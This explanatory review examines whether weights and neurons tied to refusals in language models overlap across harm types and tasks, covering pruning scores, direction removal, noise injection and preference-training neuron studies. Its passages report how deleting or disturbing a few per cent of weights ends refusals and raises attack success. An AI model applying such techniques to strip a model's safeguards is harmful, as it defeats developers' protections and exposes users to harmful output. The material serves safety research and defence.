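# Do safety-relevant parameter subsets overlap across tasks and domains?

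## What counts as a safety-relevant parameter subset, and how overlap is measured

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. What it has learned is stored in numbers called parameters, or weights; a "7B" model has about seven billion. Developers first train the model on a vast body of text. They then train it on far fewer examples to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful answers, which is called safety alignment. Several research groups have reported that the resulting refusals depend on a small part of the weights, often a few per cent. It is less clear whether different tasks, kinds of harm, languages or domains lead to the same part, and whether keeping that part fixed keeps a model safe while someone trains the rest.

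A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are grouped into layers. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in Llama-2-7B-Chat is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. Its query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens count, its value matrix determines what information they contribute, and its output matrix writes the result back. The MLP block processes each token separately, expanding its vector to a larger number of hidden units, damping some of them, and then returning the result to the original length. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible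 next token.

Safety alignment usually changes a model's existing weights rather than adding new parts. It does this through fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller dataset. The data can be harmful requests paired with refusals, or judgements about which of two answers is better. More fine-tuning can undo the alignment, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. If safety depended on a small "safety region" of weights, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could freeze that region and let training change the other weights. Customers would keep nearly all of the model's capacity to learn. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of protection as a central motive for looking for safety regions.

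### Four meanings of one name

Papers use "safety-critical parameters", "safety neurons" and "safety regions" for the results of quite different measurements.

One way to identify a safety-relevant subset is to compare the weights before and after alignment and keep those that changed. The size of this subset depends on the training. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train on rewards or preferences, and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They attribute the difference mainly to how closely the training examples resemble text the model would already produce. After supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar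 text, this method therefore selects most of the model's weights.

Another way to measure a weight's safety relevance is to set it to zero and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Repeating this test for seven billion weights is impractical, so researchers estimate the effect. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang et al., 2024) uses a score called SNIP, which multiplies each weight by the slope of the model's error with respect to that weight and averages the absolute value, |W · ∂L/∂W|, over harmful requests paired with refusals. Deleting a high-scoring weight should greatly affect how well the model predicts its own refusals.

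A third basis is activity. Researchers compare a neuron's activation on harmful requests with its activation on harmless ones, or with the activation of the same neuron in an unaligned model. *SafeSeek* (2026) defines the second comparison as the average absolute difference between the two models' activations on harmful instructions. By itself, such a difference is only a correlation. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) went further and copied activations from a preference-trained model into its less safe predecessor. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total depending on the model, recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety performance. Copying those of the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer recovered significantly less.

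The last meaning concerns directions rather than sets of weights. A direction is a combined change to many weights, each by its own small amount. It matters for safety if a short step along it makes the model stop refusing many requests. All the combinations of a few chosen directions form a subspace, which need not correspond to any individual weights.

A made-up network with five weights shows how much these meanings can differ. Its input h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The input feeds two neurons, a harm detector D and a topic neuron T, which helps choose the answer's vocabulary. The refusal score is (a·b + d·e)·h + c, and the network refuses when the score is above zero.

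| Weight | Role | Before alignment | After alignment | Score on a harmful request with this weight at zero | Slope of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | input to D | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| b | D to refusal score | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| c | constant in the refusal score | −3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| d | input to T | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| e | T to refusal score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

Before alignment, a harmful request scores −1 and the network answers it. After alignment, it scores 1 and the network refuses. Alignment changed only c, but if c is set to zero, the network still refuses the harmful request, which scores 2, and still answers a harmless one, which scores 0. The network cannot refuse harmful requests without a and b. Neuron T's activity differs most between harmful and harmless requests, at 5 and 0 respectively, but its input weight d does not affect refusal. Refusal is most sensitive to small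 changes in e. Lowering e from 0 to −0.2 reduces the harmful request's score to 0 and ends refusal. The score changes fastest when a, b, c and e change together in the proportions 1 : 2 : 1 : 5. Deletion tests cannot find e because it is already zero, and its SNIP-type score is zero for the same reason.

Real models show at least one of these gaps. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads (parallel sub-units of the attention blocks) in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For more than half of the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But deleting the best-scoring heads damaged safety less, for the same loss of general ability, than deleting weights chosen by a score that weighed safety against ordinary usefulness. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that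 had never gone through alignment separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as their aligned versions. Recognising harm seems to come largely from initial training, and refusing is a further step, which is another reason for caution about using activity to identify safety-relevant parameters.

The size of the unit also varies. Wei and colleagues select single weights, although they call them "neurons". Elsewhere, a neuron is usually one row or column of a weight matrix, or one hidden unit of an MLP block, and so involves thousands of weights. Other methods select whole layers, or entries in the small matrices learned by LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix. An overlap of 0.5 between sets of neurons is therefore not equivalent to an overlap of 0.5 between sets of weights.

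### Coincidence and protection are separate questions

Suppose that every dataset of harmful requests led to the same two weights in the invented network, a and b. The overlap would be perfect, but even if a developer froze both weights, training could still end refusal by moving e to −0.2. This is an alternative pathway, meaning a changed route through unfrozen weights that produces unsafe answers while the safety region stays the same. Wei and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real models. Lee and colleagues found a reproducible depth at which refusal can be restored in a damaged model, but they also caution that being able to locate such a place reliably doesn't mean a developer can defend it. They did find that freezing helped when only a few harmful examples had slipped into the training data.

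Low overlap also does not rule out protecting safety by freezing weights. If ten datasets give ten different regions of 3% each, a developer can freeze all ten, which together make up at most 30% of the weights. Nor does successful protection show that the regions overlap. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, kept safety nearly intact during training on ordinary tasks by changing only the 10% of weights that their score ranked least important for safety. They computed the score from one collection of harmful prompts, so the result does not show whether other prompts would have produced the same ranking.

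Different weights may also produce the same behavior. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained small models on mathematics and sorting tasks while letting only a random 1% of the weights change. They tried 20 such subsets, which shared almost no weights, and nearly all did as well as training the whole model. They explain this using the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output probabilities shift when the weights move slightly in each direction. For one model, about 44 directions accounted for nearly all of this sensitivity. If each of those directions is spread thinly over the whole network, almost any large enough subset of weights can produce movement along all of them. The argument assumes that they are spread this way, and the tasks tested reasoning, not safety. Still, the result makes low overlap harder to interpret,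 because two subsets can share hardly any weights and have the same effect on what the model does.

### Measuring overlap

The most common measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index when it compares two sets. It is the number of elements in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. If set A has ten weights, set B has four, and they share three, the union has eleven weights and the IoU is 3/11, or about 0.27. If two sets of equal size have an IoU of 0.5, they share two thirds of their members.

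The measure becomes stricter with more than two sets. Li and colleagues divide the number of elements common to all the sets by the number that appear in at least one. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5} have pairwise IoUs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.4, but only one of the five elements is in all three sets, so the joint IoU is 0.2. The joint IoU can never exceed the lowest pairwise IoU, and adding another set can never raise it.

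One-sided overlap, |A∩B|/|B|, is the share of B that lies inside A. In the example with ten and four weights, it is 3/4, while the share of A that lies inside B is 3/10. The two figures differ whenever the sets differ in size. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model on two different datasets, one run changed 36.7% of the weights and the other 14.6%. The larger set contained 67.1% of the smaller one, and the smaller contained 26.7% of the larger. A report that gives only one of these figures can make the agreement look strong or weak, depending on which it chooses.

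All of these measures need a cut-off, such as the top 3% of scores. Rank correlation needs none, because it compares how two datasets order all the weights, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Suppose one dataset ranks five weights 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same weights 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.8, but the IoU is 0 for the top one, 1 for the top two, and 0.6 for the top four. IoU at a single cut-off can mislead badly on short lists, and on long lists it is still worth checking how IoU changes with the cut-off. Rank correlation can also mislead, because it can be high when the two orders agree mainly about the millions of weights that matter to neither dataset.

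Sets and ranks also omit the sign of a change. A task vector, or weight update, is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. Researchers compare two task vectors by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries divided by the product of their lengths. If one fine-tune changes two weights by (3, 4) and a second changes them by (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A third fine-tune that changes them by (−3, −4) reverses the first, so the cosine between those two is −1. The IoU is still 1 for every pair, because all three fine-tunes changed the same weights.

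Wei and colleagues measure the overlap between two subspaces as φ = ‖UᵀV‖²/min(r, s), where the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspaces of r and s dimensions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. In a space of three weights, the plane in which only weights 1 and 2 move and the plane in which only 1 and 3 move have one direction in common, so φ is 1/2. This is the lowest score possible for two planes in three dimensions, because they always share at least a line, and it is below the average of 2/3 for random planes.

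### What chance alone produces

Every measure here also has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two random subsets each hold a share p of the weights, they have about p² in common and cover about 2p − p² together, so their expected IoU is about p/(2 − p). At 1% that is 0.005, which matches what Adewuyi and colleagues measured between their random subsets. At 3% it is 0.015, and at 5% it is 0.026. The expected IoU is much higher for large subsets. Two supervised fine-tunes that each changed a random 90% of the weights would have an IoU of 0.82.

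The one-sided overlap expected by chance is the containing set's share of all parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs differing only in random seed shared 60.5% of their changed weights, against 36.7% expected by chance, or an IoU of about 0.43 against 0.22. For rank correlation and cosine similarity, the expected value is zero, and two random vectors in billions of dimensions have a cosine very close to zero. For subspaces, the overlap expected by chance is the larger subspace's dimension divided by that of the whole space, so two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space should score about 0.024.

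Statisticians faced this problem well before language models, in feature selection, the choice of a few useful variables out of many. Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* proposed an index that corrects overlap for chance. For two sets of k items chosen from t, with o in common, the index is (ot − k²)/(k(t − k)), which is 0 on average for random sets and 1 for identical ones. Two sets of 10 out of 100 with 4 in common score 0.33. Their uncorrected IoU is 0.25, compared with roughly 0.05 for random sets of the same size.

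Overlap above chance is still weak evidence, mainly because the scores depend on weight size. SNIP multiplies by the size of the weight, and Wanda, the other score that Wei and colleagues use, multiplies |W| by the strength of the incoming signal. A large weight therefore tends to rank high whatever the prompts are about. For example, if 100 of 1,000 weights are much larger than the rest, and a score picks its top 50 at random from those 100, two runs will have about 25 weights in common out of 75, an IoU of 0.33. That is 13 times the chance level for subsets of 5%, even though the safety data had no effect on the selection. Concentration in certain layers inflates overlap in the same way. Overlap between safety subsets should therefore be compared with their overlap with a utility region, the set that the same method picks out using ordinary, harmless requests. If the subsets for two kinds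 of harm overlap no more with each other than each does with the utility region, the overlap is not specific to safety.

Statistical significance does not help much in measuring overlap. Two random 3% subsets of seven billion weights share about 6.3 million weights on average, with a standard deviation of only about 2,400. An excess of 10,000 shared weights would therefore be highly significant but of no practical interest.

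Qi and colleagues object to the weight-size factor for a different reason, which is that it assumes training will move each weight in proportion to its size. They replace this factor with the standard deviation of the weights, and the model's prediction error with a safety rating from a second model. They added random noise to the top 1% of weights under each score in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It rose from 15.3% to 59.1% with their score, 37.6% with SNIP and 36.8% with Wanda, but only to 15.6% with randomly chosen weights. Their score is designed for disturbances like noise, so the test somewhat favored it. Still, the results show that subsets of the same size, all selected for their importance to safety, can have very different effects. Their replacement factor also stays the same from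 one dataset to the next, so a comparison with harmless data is still needed.

### Three criteria for a useful region

Li and colleagues set three criteria for a safety region, adapted from research on editing single facts in a model. Reliability means that constraining or modifying the region should change how the model responds to safety-related questions, for better or worse. Locality means that the same intervention should leave the model's other abilities intact. Convergent identifiability means that different identification datasets should lead to the same region, even when each covers a different category of harm. An identification dataset is the set of prompts, with or without answers, from which a method computes a region. Ideally, the intersection over union (IoU) of the regions would be exactly 1. They say earlier work had tested the first two criteria to some extent but had not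 verified the third.

An IoU of 1 is a strict standard, because any ranking with a sharp cut-off has borderline members that a little noise will swap. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) call a method "unstable" only when a small change in the data leads to large changes in the chosen subset. Li and colleagues count deleting, scaling and freezing a region as ways to show reliability, but these tests can disagree. In the invented network, a and b pass the deletion test and fail the freezing test.

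Convergence also means little without locality. A method that always returned the model's largest weights, regardless of the prompts, would have a perfect IoU across every dataset, but deleting those weights would probably wreck the model's ability to write any sentence, including a refusal.

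## Separating safety weights from general-ability weights by pruning

The claim that safety is located in a few per cent of a model's weights goes back largely to Wei and colleagues, who studied the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat in 2024. They observed that refusing takes general ability as well as caution. To refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognise that fraud is illegal, and write a grammatical reply. Many weights that matter for refusing therefore matter for language in general. Wei and colleagues looked for the other weights, whose removal would end refusals without harming the model's other abilities.

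Wei and colleagues used pruning, which engineers developed to shrink networks by setting unimportant weights to zero, to test what the removed weights do. They chose the weights using two datasets. One paired harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, with the model's own refusals. The other contained ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca collection, excluding anything related to safety. They scored the weights using 128 examples from each dataset.

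### Two estimates of a weight's importance

SNIP estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were set to zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. Near the weight's current value W, the loss is approximately linear, so setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about −W · ∂L/∂W. SNIP averages the absolute value of this product to get the weight's score. The score can be inaccurate when the loss curves between W and zero, and it ignores interactions between weights that are removed together.

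Wanda scores each weight only by its effect on the output of the matrix that contains it. The score is |W| · ‖X‖, where ‖X‖ is the Euclidean norm of the weight's input values across all tokens in the recorded answers. This is exactly how far the matrix's output would move if that weight alone were removed. The scores only approximate the effect of removing several weights in the same row, because their contributions can add up or cancel.

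The two scores can disagree completely, as in this invented 2×2 matrix, scored on one harmful request and its refusal:

| Position | Weight | Slope of the loss | Input strength ‖X‖ | SNIP | Wanda | Estimated change in loss at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Row 1, column 2 | −1 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Row 2, column 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
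| Row 2, column 2 | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.3 |

If we take the top-scoring weight in each row, SNIP selects −1 and 0.5, and Wanda selects 2 and 3. The last column shows that deleting the weight of 0.5 would make the refusal less likely, but deleting the weight of −1 would make it slightly more likely. SNIP counts both as important for safety because its score is an absolute value.

Wei and colleagues rank weights within each row, as in the example, so every row of every matrix contributes the same share to the top 5%. Ranking within rows works well for pruning language models, but it spreads the initial safety set evenly over the network, so we can't tell from its location which layers matter most.

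### Subtracting general ability

Wei and colleagues isolate safety weights by taking the top q% of weights on the safety data and discarding any that are also in the top p% on the utility data. They write this set difference as S(p,q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p). In the small matrix, SNIP selected −1 and 0.5 for safety. If it selects −1 and 3 when run on harmless requests, only 0.5 remains.

They also built ActSVD, a version that works with directions. It multiplies a weight matrix W by its recorded inputs X and applies singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions along which the outputs WX vary most. If the columns of U are the top r directions, UUᵀW is the matrix of rank r or less whose outputs stay closest to the original outputs. Each direction accounts for one rank of the matrix.

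Doing this with both datasets gives a projection Πˢ onto the main safety directions and a projection Πᵘ onto the main utility directions. The part to remove is ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW, where I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose the utility direction is (1, 0), the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), and one column of W is (1, 2). Projecting the column onto the safety direction gives (1.32, 1.76). Dropping the part along the utility direction leaves (0, 1.76), and subtracting that from the column gives (1, 0.24), so the matrix's output along the utility direction is unchanged.

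### What removal did

Wei and colleagues measured general ability as average accuracy on six multiple-choice and yes/no benchmarks, on which the unpruned 7B model scored 0.58. They measured safety on 100 further AdvBench requests under three conditions. The first was ordinary use, the second added a string of characters optimised to defeat refusals, and the third drew five random samples per request without the usual chat formatting and counted the request as a failure if any answer was unsafe.

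Without any subtraction, removing the weights with the highest safety scores ended refusals but cut accuracy to about 0.35. Removing the single top safety direction from each matrix cut accuracy to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the benchmarks have two options and three usually have four. The model had in effect stopped working, so its failure to refuse is weak evidence about safety.

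Subtraction changed the result considerably. The table gives some of the outcomes for the 7B model:

| Removal after subtracting utility | Attack success, ordinary use | With optimised string | With repeated sampling | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
| 2.10% of weights | 70% | 99% | 91% | 0.53 |
| 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| Top 6 safety directions per matrix | 71% | 97% | 91% | 0.58 |

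The figures of about 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks come from results like these. Both are upper limits on what Wei and colleagues removed. They searched over many thresholds and reported the best trade-offs, but did not measure the size of a region with natural boundaries. The two percentages also aren't comparable, because changing six of 4,096 ranks can alter every weight in the matrix.

Describing accuracy as "above 0.5" understates the loss of general ability, because the drop from 0.58 to 0.51 is about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The weight removals that did not lower accuracy left ordinary refusals almost intact and only made the model easier to attack. Removing directions instead ended most ordinary refusals with no measured loss of general ability. Weight removal had a similar effect on the 13B model. Removing 1.72% of its weights raised attack success in ordinary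 use to 96%, but accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.60 after removals of under 1%.

Another weakness is that Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked stock refusal phrases. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of test counts degenerate and off-topic text as success. Some of the "unsafe" answers from the damaged Llama models may therefore have been useless.

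Wei and colleagues computed SNIP scores once from full refusals and once from only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", and the trade-offs looked much the same. The weights they found may have more to do with starting a refusal than with detecting harm more broadly.

### Overlap between safety and utility weights

Wei and colleagues also compared the top 5% of safety weights with the top 5% of utility weights, matrix by matrix, in the 7B model. The overlap, measured by intersection over union (IoU), was lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. Comparing the top 100 directions for each dataset gave the same pattern. They concluded that MLP layers seem to encode more differentiated behavior.

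They plotted these overlaps without showing the chance level, which is an IoU of 0.026 for two random 5% subsets, but their other results allow a rough comparison. Subtracting the top 5% of utility weights from the top 5% of safety weights left 2.41% of the weights, so about 2.6% were in both sets. This gives an average IoU of about 0.35, more than ten times the chance level. MLP matrices hold about two thirds of the weights in the model's layers. Even if the safety and utility sets were identical in the attention layers, the MLP layers would need an IoU of about 0.15 to produce this much overlap.

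Safety and utility weights therefore overlap heavily in both attention and MLP layers, though less in the MLP layers. Because both rankings favor large weights, this difference could also arise if weight sizes vary more within attention matrices. Comparing two unrelated sets of harmless prompts in the same way would show how much overlap the scoring produces by itself.

### Does subtraction discover a region or build one?

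Part of the separation is true by definition. S(p,q) cannot contain a top utility weight, and ΔW cannot change the output along a top utility direction. S(p,q) also cannot exceed q% of the weights, so its small size is not a finding. Removing the weights that remain in the set might have had no effect on refusals, if every weight that mattered for refusing had also mattered for ordinary language. The empirical finding is that removing them ended most refusals.

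Even so, removing these weights shows only that the model needs them to refuse, not that refusal is located in them. Orgad and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that the model collapses when only the weights the method selects are kept and the rest are set to zero.

Their experiments give better evidence on whether the subtraction itself creates the separation. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers once its refusals have been bypassed, rather than weights that help it refuse. They still used the set difference, but kept the sign of the SNIP score so that they selected only weights whose deletion should make harmful answers less likely. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers in three models, even when the models could no longer refuse. The models kept most of their general abilities, but they followed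 instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice.

Subtraction does not isolate every ability. When Orgad and colleagues tried it on factual knowledge, using trivia questions, the ability to write harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to trivia accuracy. They also removed random weights, matched to the original selection in number and in weight size within each matrix, and neither harmful answers nor general ability changed. The original effect therefore depended on which weights were removed, not just on their number and size. Removing the next-ranked weights also reduced harmful answers, but less than removing the top-ranked ones, so the region has no sharp boundary.

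The outcome also depended on how the model had been trained. Orgad and colleagues compared checkpoints from successive training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. With refusals disabled and trivia accuracy allowed to fall by at most 0.10, pruning reduced harmfulness scores by 38.5% in the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% in the one from the next stage, which trained the model to prefer the better of two answers. The researchers caution that this comparison can't single out preference training as the cause, but the pruning method was the same at each stage, so the difference must come from the model.

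The same experiments suggest that the weights involved in different kinds of harm overlap. Pruning weights identified from one kind, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about others, such as hate speech. The sets of weights for two kinds of harm overlapped substantially, while a set for one kind of harm shared almost nothing with a set for trivia questions. Format may explain some of this difference, because all the harmful examples came from AdvBench and had long answers from a jailbroken model, while trivia answers are typically short.

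The refusal weights found by Wei and colleagues may not be the only ones of their kind. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Orgad and colleagues weakened refusals by deleting weights that suppress harmful answers. Wei and colleagues' method removes about 2,600 times as many weights to similar effect, and the overlap between the two sets was 0.02%. Because the sets differ so much in size, the meaning of this figure depends on how overlap was measured. If it is the share of the smaller set that lies in the larger one, the two sets are almost entirely separate. If it is intersection over union (IoU), the highest possible value is about 0.04%, so about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

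Subtracting utility weights can also remove the most reproducible part of a safety region. Li and colleagues used SNIP to identify safety regions in Llama-2-7B-Chat from ten sets of harmful requests. The IoU across the ten regions fell from 0.29 to 0.18 when they removed the utility weights. The weights shared by all ten regions were disproportionately weights for general ability.

Wei and colleagues suggested that models might be safer if their safety weights were harder to isolate, especially since freezing those weights did little to stop fine-tuning from undoing refusals. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, pursued a similar aim with directions in a model's activations, the values that pass between its layers. They found a direction whose removal disabled refusal, trained the model to refuse with that direction blocked, and repeated the process,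 keeping all the earlier directions blocked each time. Across five models, this reduced the success of six kinds of attack by 90.3% to 97.3%. Training seems to affect how concentrated refusal is, so the 3% figure for Llama-2-Chat may not apply to other models.

### Expected Safety Impact

In April 2026, Qi and colleagues proposed Expected Safety Impact (ESI) as a replacement for SNIP. The score is ESI(θᵢ) = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|, where S(θ) is the average safety rating of a model's answers to harmful requests when its weights are θ, and σ is the standard deviation, which replaces the weight size used in SNIP.

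SNIP estimates how deleting a weight would affect the probability of a recorded refusal. ESI estimates how a typical change in the weight would affect the safety of whatever the model writes, so it also works on models that rarely refuse. It can also detect weights that SNIP cannot, such as e in the invented five-weight network, which would have the highest ESI score if every weight had the same σ. A single copy of a model has only one value for each weight, so σ has to describe a group of weights, such as a matrix, and the ranking within a group depends only on the slope.

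The rating comes from a second model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, which estimates the probability that an answer is safe. The slope of this rating can't be calculated directly because the language model writes its answer by choosing discrete tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of possible tokens and match the two models' vocabularies, which lets them calculate the slope with respect to the language model's weights. Using another rating model made little difference. Adding noise to the top 1% of weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised attack success to 59.3% with that model, compared with 59.1% with Llama-Guard-3-8B.

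The same test on larger models gave similar results. The table shows attack success on HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, before and after adding noise to 1% of the weights:

| Model | No noise | Random weights | Top SNIP weights | Top ESI weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (dense) | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (dense) | 19.5% | 20.1% | 31.8% | 45.9% |
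| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct (mixture of experts) | 20.1% | 21.2% | 47.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (mixture of experts) | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

Qi and colleagues counted only answers that a judge model rated as fully carrying out the harmful request. This standard is much stricter than checking for missing refusal phrases, and it implies that the disturbed models could still write relevant answers. However, they did not report general ability after adding noise or subtract utility weights. The test therefore supports reliability, in Li and colleagues' terms, but gives only indirect evidence of locality. It improves on SNIP for finding weights that affect safety, but does not show whether those weights are separate from the ones for general ability.

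ESI ranks weights across the whole model, so it can also show where the high-scoring ones are. Qi and colleagues added up the scores within each layer. In dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the totals were highest in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of the attention blocks and in the MLPs. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some or all of its MLP blocks with many parallel ones, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In these models, the totals were highest in the experts in the late layers. Because the totals are sums, parts with more weights tend to have higher ones, and the experts hold most of the weights in such models. That could explain why the experts had the highest totals, but not why those totals were in the late layers rather than the middle ones.

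## Neurons changed by seven kinds of preference training

Pruning removes parts of a finished model to find out which ones refusal depends on. Another approach is to train copies of one model towards different aims and compare what each kind of training changes. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with seven preference datasets. They revised the paper for NeurIPS 2025 under the title *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*.

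A neuron in their work is one hidden unit of an MLP block. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 of them, 11,008 in each layer. They took the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no alignment training, and fine-tuned each on about 110,000 conversations between people and chatbots. They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. For safety, the pairs came from HH-Harmless, about 42,500 conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from an AI system.

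All this training used (IA)³, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns one multiplier for each neuron's activity. In Llama-2-7B, the number of multipliers is about 0.005% of the number of weights. Chen and colleagues chose this method because comparing a neuron before and after training makes sense only if its role stays the same, and full fine-tuning might change that role.

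### Change scores and activation patching

To score the neurons, the researchers had the model from before preference training answer 200 prompts. The models from before and after preference training both read these prompts and answers, and the researchers recorded each neuron's activity at every token of the answers, about 40,000 readings per neuron. The change score is the root mean square of the differences:

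S = √( Σ(a₁ − a₂)² / N )

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activity in the two models on the same token, and N is the number of answer tokens. If the activity differs by 0.3 on one token and by −0.4 on another, the score is √((0.09 + 0.16)/2), or about 0.35, although the average difference is −0.05. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling out. It also removes the sign, so two kinds of training that push a neuron equally far in opposite directions give it the same score.

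Few neurons changed much. In Llama-2-7B, 876 scored above 0.1, and the cut-off for the top 20,000 was around 0.035.

A large change in activity may not affect the answer, so Chen and colleagues tested for an effect with dynamic activation patching, which works one token at a time. The aligned model processes the text so far, and the researchers store the activity of the chosen neurons. The less safe model then processes the same text with the stored values in place of its own, while its other neurons work as usual. The researchers add the token it produces to the text and repeat the cycle until the answer ends. Earlier patching methods measured the effect only on the next token, which is too little to judge whether a whole answer is safe.

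A separate "cost model" graded the answers, with lower scores for safer ones. An answer suggesting pranks to play on a senile person scored 23.4, and a refusal to help steal an ambulance scored −19.6. The scores correlated with GPT-4's harmlessness ratings at −0.77.

The figure of over 90% for patching the top 20,000 neurons is a share of the aligned model's score on BeaverTails, a benchmark of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. But all three fine-tuned models already scored below zero before patching, so this percentage flatters the method. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement from preference training that patching restored, which follows from the published scores:

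| Model | BeaverTails | RedTeam | HarmBench | JailbreakLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 102% | 104% | 81% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 87% | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma-7B | 81% | 67% | 71% | 77% |

The researchers identified the neurons using HH-Harmless prompts, and the neurons' effect carried over to all four benchmarks, though often only in part. Patching hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary Wikipedia text. The effect also depended on which neurons the researchers patched, and it dropped off quickly as they moved to groups of 20,000 lower in the ranking.

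Information about harm is spread much more widely across neurons. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from neuron activity at the end of a prompt, whether the answer would be harmful. It was right 79.4% of the time using 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% of the time using 1,500 random neurons.

The highest-ranked neurons also have no obvious connection with harm. Each neuron raises the probability of certain words, and for the top safety neurons these included food words, conjunctions and closing brackets. This fits with *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2025), which found that the few "toxic neurons" some researchers had used to explain DPO's effect on toxic language accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of that effect in four models. DPO shifted activity across all the MLP neurons, which is harder to reconcile with a compact safety region. The 20,000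 neurons with the largest changes can restore most of the safety gain, but many small changes elsewhere could account for the gaps in the table.

### Agreement between training runs

Chen and colleagues repeated the training five times with different random seeds. Both the overlap between the resulting sets of safety neurons and the Spearman correlation between their rankings exceeded 95%. Chance could not have produced this agreement, since two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama-2-7B would share about 5.7% of their members.

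Some of this stability may come from the training method. (IA)³ multiplies activity, so a 10% increase raises one neuron's activity from 5 to 5.5 but another's only from 0.5 to 0.55. Neurons that were already very active therefore tend to get high change scores, and because all runs start from the same base model, these are the same neurons each time. SNIP and Wanda have the same problem, since their scores favor large weights. Ranking neurons by their activity before preference training would show how much of the agreement this effect explains.

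To compare objectives, Chen and colleagues ran preference training separately on seven datasets: two for safety (HH-Harmless and RewardBench-Safety), two for helpfulness (HH-Helpful and Stanford Human Preferences), two for reasoning (RewardBench-Reasoning and H4 Stack Exchange) and one for information extraction (IEFeedback). They then ranked the neurons by change score for each dataset and compared the rankings. In Llama-2-7B, the safety and helpfulness rankings correlated highly with each other and much less with the rankings for reasoning and information extraction. An outside summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* gives the correlation between safety and helpfulness as above 0.95. If that is right, switching from safety to helpfulness changed the ranking only slightly more than changing the random seed did.

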